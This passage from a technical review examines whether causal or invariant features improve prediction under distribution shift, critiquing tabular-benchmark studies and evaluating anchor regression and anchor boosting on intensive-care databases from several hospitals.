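They also drew 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks and trained four of the best methods on them, for 280,000 models in total. Again, only one task had subsets that clearly beat the full set. The large number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The income task has 23 features and therefore about 8.4 million subsets. The 500 drawn are 0.006% of these, so they could easily have missed a good stable set.

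The exception in both checks was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. The models are trained on about 700 schools and tested on ten others. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, but the mix of skills differs greatly between the schools. A model can estimate the effect of a skill poorly if the skill was rare in training, even if its effect is the same everywhere. The way the skill is encoded may also have made the full set less accurate. The skill has many categories, and the first version of the paper reports that removing a feature of this kind greatly improved accuracy in the training schools too.

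Removing features from the full set showed which non-causal ones were useful. For predicting income, these included marital status, the survey year and insurance through an employer. None has an obvious direct effect on income, but all carry information about a person's economic situation.

### Where the theory makes no promise

The minimax result for causal features assumes that the model includes all the parents of the response, that there is no hidden confounding, and that environments do not act directly on the response. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict this theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind.

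The environments often break the third assumption. The hypertension task trains on people of low or normal weight and tests on people who are overweight or obese. Body weight affects blood pressure, so the variable that defines the environments is probably a cause of the response. Once it is removed from the features, no set of the remaining features is guaranteed to be invariant. The unemployment task has the same problem because it holds out people without a high-school diploma, and education affects the chance of finding work.

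Real environments often differ in causes of the response, so such splits are a fair test of the advice to use only causal features, though they are poorly suited to testing how well it works when the theory's conditions hold.

The shifts may also have been too mild or affected the wrong variables. Nastl and Hardt simulated shifts of up to 10 in the features, the response and the confounders of a small causal model. Using all features gave the best accuracy in the new environment unless only the effects of the response shifted. Even then, the causal features were more accurate only when the shift was strong, which agrees with the crossing point calculated earlier for pooled and causal fits.

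### A reply: stable features that are not causes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined income, voting and public health coverage, three tasks in which the full feature set had its largest lead. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of "concept shift", a change in how features relate to the response.

Several causal features were among those that changed most. These were race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or cognition in the public coverage task. Many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the supposed causes were either misclassified or affected by hidden confounders, and that the full feature set did better because it contained stable non-causal features.

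The measurements do not quite prove this, because they describe one feature at a time. Age and disability may both affect health coverage and together form an invariant set of causes. But if older people are more often disabled in one environment than in another, the relation between age alone and coverage can still change. The environment may also affect the response directly. For example, the environments in the public coverage task separate people with and without a disability, and disability can qualify a person for public insurance.

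Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which

$$y = a x + s\,b^\top r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ denotes the non-causal ones. In the training data, $s = 1$. A regression on all features does better than one on $x$ alone if $s$ is still 1 in the test data, but worse if $s = -1$.

We can work out where the two regressions tie. Suppose that all features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise has variance 1. With plenty of data, the expected squared errors are

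$$1 + (1-s)^2\lVert b\rVert^2 \quad\text{with all features}, \qquad 1 + s^2\lVert b\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } x \text{ alone}.$$

They are equal at $s = 1/2$. The unstable features therefore remain worth using until their effect falls below half of its training value.

The simulation shows that unstable features can be harmful, but it has little to do with causality. $x$ and $r$ enter the equation for $y$ in the same way, and if $a$ changed instead of $s$, it would be better to leave out the "causal" feature.

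The reply separates invariance from causality, as the stable blanket does, but it does not show that selecting features for stability improves predictions on these data. The full set did best even though it still contained race and place of birth. Showing that invariance helps would require selecting features by their stability in the training environments alone, then getting better predictions in the new environment than the full set gives. Machlanski and colleagues did not try this on the real data, and it would be impossible in tasks with only one training environment.

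### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of the full feature set to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions because it carries information about these confounders.

The earlier model with a shifted confounder shows how this works. Let $H := t + \varepsilon_H$, $X := H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, with all noise variances equal to 1. Now add a proxy, $W := H + \varepsilon_W$, which neither affects $Y$ nor is affected by it. In an environment with shift $t$, the best predictions are

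$$\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X) = 2X + t, \qquad \mathbb{E}(Y\mid X, W) = \tfrac53X + \tfrac23W + \tfrac23t.$$

With the proxy, the prediction depends less on the environment. If $t = 0$ in training and $t = 3$ in the new environment, a regression on $X$ has an expected squared error of 12, and adding $W$ reduces it to 6.3. In the diabetes task, blood pressure and cholesterol may help in the same way, since both tend to rise with the missing variable, age.

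The argument about proxies is convincing, but the rest of the paper's evidence is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the environment adds about the response once the features are known. For seven of eight data sets, their estimate is between 1.9 and 2.1. A yes-or-no response contains at most 1 bit of information, so these values are impossible and the estimator must be badly biased.

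Their theorem on hidden confounders also has a problem. It combines two inequalities that depend on a quantity measuring how the features, the response and the environment share information. One inequality requires this quantity to be at most zero and the other requires it to be at least zero, so the theorem holds only when it is exactly zero. That is not true in general, so the theorem does not support their broader conclusion that models should learn relations specific to each environment.

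### Can the benchmarks reward invariance?

A data set can show an advantage for stable features only if the correlations between unstable features and the target reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, make this a condition for a useful benchmark. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal lack "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and on new data. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the feature set that was best on familiar data was also best on new data, as we would expect if few of the useful correlations reversed.

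Image benchmarks have similar limits. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that earlier data sets covered only a narrow range of shifts, and that many reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) distinguishes two groups of benchmarks. In the coloured digits and Waterbirds, a simple misleading signal changes strongly, which favours methods that use environment labels. In collections such as DomainBed (the seven image benchmarks from the previous section), the shifts can be subtle and involve many features at once.

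Even a favourable benchmark may show only a small benefit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports the following accuracies in the new environment for one version of the coloured digits.

| Training images | Pooled training | IRM | Trained without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With more images, pooled training almost caught up, because shape was informative enough for the network to rely on it. More data would not close this gap if colour predicted better than shape in training, as in the original version of the test.

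The criticism of benchmarks can become circular. If a data set counts as suitable only when models using stable features perform best on it, no result can count against those models. Researchers therefore need to choose test cases before comparing models, based on what is known about the distribution shift. Nastl and Hardt say that those who recommend causal methods should find such cases, and they suggest two from medicine.

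A 1997 model predicted deaths from pneumonia, using records from 78 hospitals, to identify patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. At home they would lose that protection, so the correlation between asthma and survival could reverse. Using only causal features would not solve the problem, because asthma is itself a cause of the outcome and the treatment that follows from it changes. A model would have to separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care.

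In the other case, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell sharply in 2008, when the hospital replaced its records system, but it fell much less when experts had first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into a single feature. These grouped features were stable because a patient's heart rate, for example, means the same thing whichever system records it, and they need not be causes of death.

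## Did anchor regression improve predictions for unseen hospitals?

Anchor regression improved predictions for some unseen hospitals, mostly by small amounts. Londschien and colleagues ran the largest test of the method so far, on records of about 400,000 intensive-care patients. When they predicted a measure of kidney function in databases left out of training, a version built on decision trees reduced the mean squared error by around 1% for four databases and around 3% for a children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by around 1–3% for the children's hospital and two other databases. They report no gain from either version in the remaining two databases.

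The records come from nine databases on three continents.

| Database | Hospitals and years | Patients | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals, 2015–2016 | 188,257 | yes |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | yes |
| HiRID | Switzerland, 2008–2016 | 33,586 | yes |
| MIMIC-III (older part) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | yes |
| SICdb | Salzburg, 2013–2021 | 21,403 | yes |
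| AUMCdb | Amsterdam, 2003–2016 | 19,993 | yes |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago, 2020–2022 | 22,969 | no |
| PICdb | Children's hospital in China, 2010–2018 | 12,565 | no |
| Zigong | Chinese hospital, patients with suspected infection, 2019–2020 | 2,583 | no |

To test on one of the first six databases, Londschien and colleagues trained on the other five. They expected the last three to differ most in patients or recorded variables, so they called these "truly out-of-distribution" and, in the main experiments, used them only for testing.

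The two MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital, before and after it changed its records system. When one is the test database, the other is in the training data, so the result shows how well the model predicts in another period and with another records system, rather than in a new hospital. The older database also includes newborns, whom the other five training databases exclude.

Two of the four tasks were to predict the logarithm of lactate 4 hours ahead and of creatinine 24 hours ahead. Lactate in the blood is high in circulatory failure, and creatinine is high when the kidneys work poorly. The other two tasks were yes-or-no predictions of circulatory failure within 8 hours and severe kidney injury within 48 hours. Each model used 100 to 200 features that summarised a patient's recent measurements and treatments.

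The definitions of the yes-or-no outcomes differ slightly between databases. PICdb and Zigong contain few readings of mean blood pressure, so the researchers could classify a patient there as free of circulatory failure without one. They made a similar allowance for missing urine measurements in all three test-only databases. The guarantee for anchor regression does not cover such changes in how the response is defined. The lactate and creatinine tasks don't have this problem.

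### Anchor boosting

A linear model can miss interactions, such as a drug that matters only at low blood pressure. Londschien and colleagues therefore also developed anchor boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. Let $f_i$ be the current prediction for row $i$, $r_i = y_i - f_i$ its residual and $\bar r_e$ the mean residual in database $e$. With the database label as the anchor, the loss is

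$$\ell(f) = \frac12\sum_i r_i^2 + \frac{\gamma-1}{2}\sum_e n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}.$$

This is the anchor regression objective with a flexible function in place of the linear one. The algorithm minimises it in small steps:

1. Start by predicting the average response for every row.
2. For each row, compute the negative gradient of the loss, $r_i + (\gamma-1)\,\bar r_e$.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts these values from the patient's features.
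4. Keep the tree's splits, but recalculate the value in each leaf to minimise the anchor loss.
5. Add a tenth of the tree's prediction to $f$, and return to step 2 until there are 1,000 trees.

Suppose a row has a residual of 0.2 in a database where the mean residual is 0.5. Ordinary boosting would fit the next tree to 0.2. With $\gamma = 4$, anchor boosting fits it to $0.2 + 3\times0.5 = 1.7$. The tree can't split on the database label, so it splits on patient features that explain why predictions are too low in that database.

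The fourth step prevents the algorithm from overshooting. If one leaf contained exactly the rows of that database, the average gradient value in it would be 2, although adding 0.5 is enough to remove the mean error. In general a leaf contains rows from several databases, and changing its value alters the best values for the other leaves. Anchor boosting therefore solves for all of them together:

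$$\hat\beta = -\big(M^\top H M\big)^{-1}M^\top g, \qquad H = \mathrm{Id} + (\gamma-1)P_A.$$

The matrix $M$ records which leaf each row falls into, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Because the loss is quadratic, this second-order update gives the exact best leaf values. An early version without it failed to converge for $\gamma\ge50$, even when each tree's contribution was a thousandth or less.

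For yes-or-no outcomes, coded as $y = \pm1$, the model predicts a probability $\Phi(f)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The usual log-likelihood replaces the squared error, and the penalty uses $r = y\,\varphi(f)/\Phi(yf)$ as the residual. The more common logistic function would make the loss non-convex, which could make the leaf updates unstable.

Anchor boosting lacks the worst-case guarantee of linear anchor regression. The only result is preliminary and covers infinite $\gamma$, so no finite value is guaranteed to protect against shifts of a particular size. Trees do have a practical advantage under large shifts, because their predictions stay constant outside the training range, whereas a linear model's can grow without limit.

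### Results by task and database

The clearest results are for kidney function.

| Task and model | Databases | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Log creatinine, boosting | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III, NWICU | Squared error about 1% lower |
| Log creatinine, boosting | PICdb | Squared error about 3% lower |
| Log creatinine, linear | SICdb, Zigong, PICdb | Squared error about 1–3% lower |
| Log creatinine, linear | eICU, MIMIC-III | Smaller reductions |
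| Kidney injury, boosting | Some databases | Precision-recall score about 1% higher |
| Kidney injury, boosting | PICdb | Precision-recall score about 4% higher |

The precision-recall score is the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of true cases the model detects. It is commonly used for rare events.

For log creatinine, Londschien and colleagues report that neither the linear nor the boosted version of anchor regression improved predictions in AUMCdb or MIMIC-IV. Predictions improved in HiRID and NWICU only with boosting, and in SICdb and Zigong only with the linear model. Since the two versions helped in different databases, the benefit evidently depends on the type of model and not only on how far a database had shifted.

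Results for the other two tasks were less consistent. Linear anchor regression could reduce the error for log lactate in SICdb, NWICU and PICdb, and the pattern for boosting was similar but noisier. Predictions of circulatory failure also improved in only some databases. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "not uniformly positive across all settings".

Children normally have less creatinine in their blood than adults, which may help explain the result for PICdb. The average log creatinine there was −0.38, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 in the six training databases. A model trained mainly on adults could easily predict values too high on average, and the anchor penalty is meant to reduce this kind of error.

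### Choosing γ without local data

These percentages are the improvements possible when $\gamma$ suits the test database. A hospital without outcome data of its own has to choose $\gamma$ using other hospitals' data. Londschien and colleagues did this by leaving out one training database at a time and picking the $\gamma$ with the smallest average error on the databases left out. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They consider this reasonable for the six training databases but too small for the three most dissimilar databases, which need the most protection.

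Choosing $\gamma$ by the worst error instead of the average would be closer to the theory, but the worst error would mostly reflect the noisiest database. The theorem for linear anchor regression implies that the largest errors occur where the shifts are largest. In these data, however, some databases are simply harder to predict, and the error varies much more between databases than it does with $\gamma$.

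An analyst also cannot easily set $\gamma$ from a guess about the size of future shifts, because the best $\gamma$ for the linear models varied with $\lambda$, the strength of an ordinary penalty on large coefficients. When $\lambda$ was ten times as large, the best $\gamma$ was about a tenth as large. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this. Boosting showed no such clear pattern.

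### Is a 1% gain substantial?

Londschien and colleagues argue that it can be, because a local model may need many more patients to improve by the same amount. They trained models on random samples of 25, 35, 50 or more patients from the test database to find how many patients a purely local model needed to match the external one. Anchor boosting could roughly double that number for MIMIC-III, and linear anchor regression could do the same for eICU, SICdb and Zigong.

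Their argument depends on how quickly a local model is still improving. Suppose its error with $n$ patients is $1 + 20/n$. Reducing the error by a further 1% takes about 1,040 more patients if the model already has 1,000, but only about six more if it has 100. A small percentage improvement can therefore be equivalent to a lot of extra data, but only when more data barely improves the local model.

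Another comparison supports their case. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) trained a single large model on 650,000 patient stays for many tasks and hospitals. Quadrupling the external data improved predictions in a new hospital about as much as doubling the local data. If the same rule held here, the best anchor results would match the gain from quadrupling the external data. Changing $\gamma$ is far easier than collecting that much data, since anchor boosting takes under a minute to train on a million rows.

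The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain from anchor regression, but a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients matched the external model, with or without the anchor penalty. The database has usable creatinine data for 5,053 patients at this hospital. Although anchor regression improved the external model, a hospital like this would have little reason to use that model once it had collected some data.

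This also complicates the claim that the method helps most in the most dissimilar databases. PICdb had the largest percentage gain, but its gain measured in patients was relatively small. By that measure, eICU and MIMIC-III, both training databases, were among those that gained most.

### Which variables can serve as anchors?

The main experiments used the database label, but Londschien and colleagues also tried:

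- the database label combined with the type of admission, insurance, ward and year;
- codes for the patient's diagnoses;
- the identity of each patient.

With every choice, linear anchor regression could reduce the error for log lactate in SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Results for the other tasks were similar.

The diagnosis codes are the most surprising case, because an anchor is supposed to be exogenous (unaffected by the other variables), and a diagnosis depends on the patient's condition. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations of this assumption. One possible reason is that hospitals differ in their mix of diagnoses, so a model with similar average errors across diagnoses may transfer better.

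But a bad anchor can do harm. Suppose the anchor is an effect of the response:

$$Y := X + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad A := Y + \varepsilon_A,$$

where $X$ and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares finds the correct coefficient, 1, and has an expected squared error of 1 however far $X$ shifts. Anchor regression gives

$$b^\gamma = \frac{1+2k}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\gamma-1}{3}.$$

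At $\gamma = 4$ the coefficient is 1.5. The error is 1.25 without a shift and 3.5 when $X$ shifts by 3, so the penalty makes the model less accurate and less robust. A diagnosis of kidney failure could be such an anchor when the response is creatinine. Diagnosis codes were harmless or useful in these intensive-care databases, but an analyst should still test an endogenous anchor on held-out hospitals before relying on it.

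### Earlier comparisons between hospitals

Earlier studies of intensive-care data gave little reason to expect any improvement. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) used 334,812 stays from AUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV. They trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, and found that none of five methods designed for new environments was consistently better than pooled training.

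The preprint of that study, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), gives the results for each database. The table shows some of the kidney injury results, each from models trained on the other three databases. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random case than to a random non-case.

| Method | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
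| Pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| REx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

REx produced the largest gain in the study, for HiRID, but did much worse than pooling in the other three databases. Group DRO was the safest alternative, as it was significantly better than pooling in two of the 12 combinations of task and database and never significantly worse.

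Training on more varied data helped more reliably than anchor regression. A model trained on one database could lose up to 0.21 when applied to another, while models trained on pooled databases often matched the best single-database model. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with more hospitals in the training data, a new hospital is more likely to resemble at least one of them.

That could explain why studies within eICU found little to correct. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) treated US regions as environments, but ordinary models already transferred well between them. On clinical images, domain generalisation methods brought marginal gains, and only when a misleading correlation was strong. In *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care* (2022), Spathis and Hyland had difficulty finding eICU hospitals where models fail.

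Londschien and colleagues' results don't contradict Rockenschaub and colleagues' as much as they may seem to. Rockenschaub and colleagues did not test anchor regression, and they trained on only three databases at a time, while Londschien and colleagues used five or six. Rockenschaub and colleagues' score also depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can miss improvements in the average prediction, such as correcting a model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same amount. The difference in scores can't be the whole explanation, because anchor boosting also improved the precision-recall score for kidney injury, and that score depends on ranking too.

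The two studies also report gains differently. Rockenschaub and colleagues chose all settings using the training databases, whereas the 1% and 3% gains assume a favourable $\gamma$. If we picked the best method for each database in the table after seeing the results, the specialised methods would also look useful for HiRID and eICU.

### When local data take over

A hospital that can collect some outcome data has a third option besides the external model and a purely local one. It can refit the external model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues do this by minimising

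$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{local}}(y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_{\text{source}}$ holds the coefficients of the external model. With a single predictor of mean square 1 and $\alpha = 10$, ten local rows give the local and external coefficients equal weight, and 90 rows give the local one 90% of the weight. For boosting, they keep each tree's splits and move its leaf values part of the way towards those that fit the local patients best. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Local data also help with the choice of $\gamma$, which they select by cross-validation on the local patients.

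This leads to three regimes:

| Local data | Best approach |
|---|---|
| Very few patients | Use the external model unchanged |
| A moderate number | Refit the external model |
| Many patients | Train on local data only |

The point at which refitting starts to help varies by database and task, and Londschien and colleagues give no general figure. For the training databases other than SICdb, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external model. Refitting remained the best option beyond that point, and external data stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. These numbers were much lower for SICdb and the three test-only databases. In PICdb, a local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external model on log lactate and log creatinine.

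The upper figures are partly extrapolated. Once the researchers had set aside patients for testing, only eICU had more than 50,000 left for training, and only for the two kidney tasks. For the other databases, the researchers extended the fitted curves beyond the available data.

Another study of children also found that local data could be more useful than a large external data set. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models trained on a database from many institutions did much worse at a single hospital than on other multi-institution data, but the same method worked very well when the researchers retrained it on that hospital's records. They suggest that the outcome was partly local, since admission to intensive care also depends on free beds, staffing and the hospital's rules.
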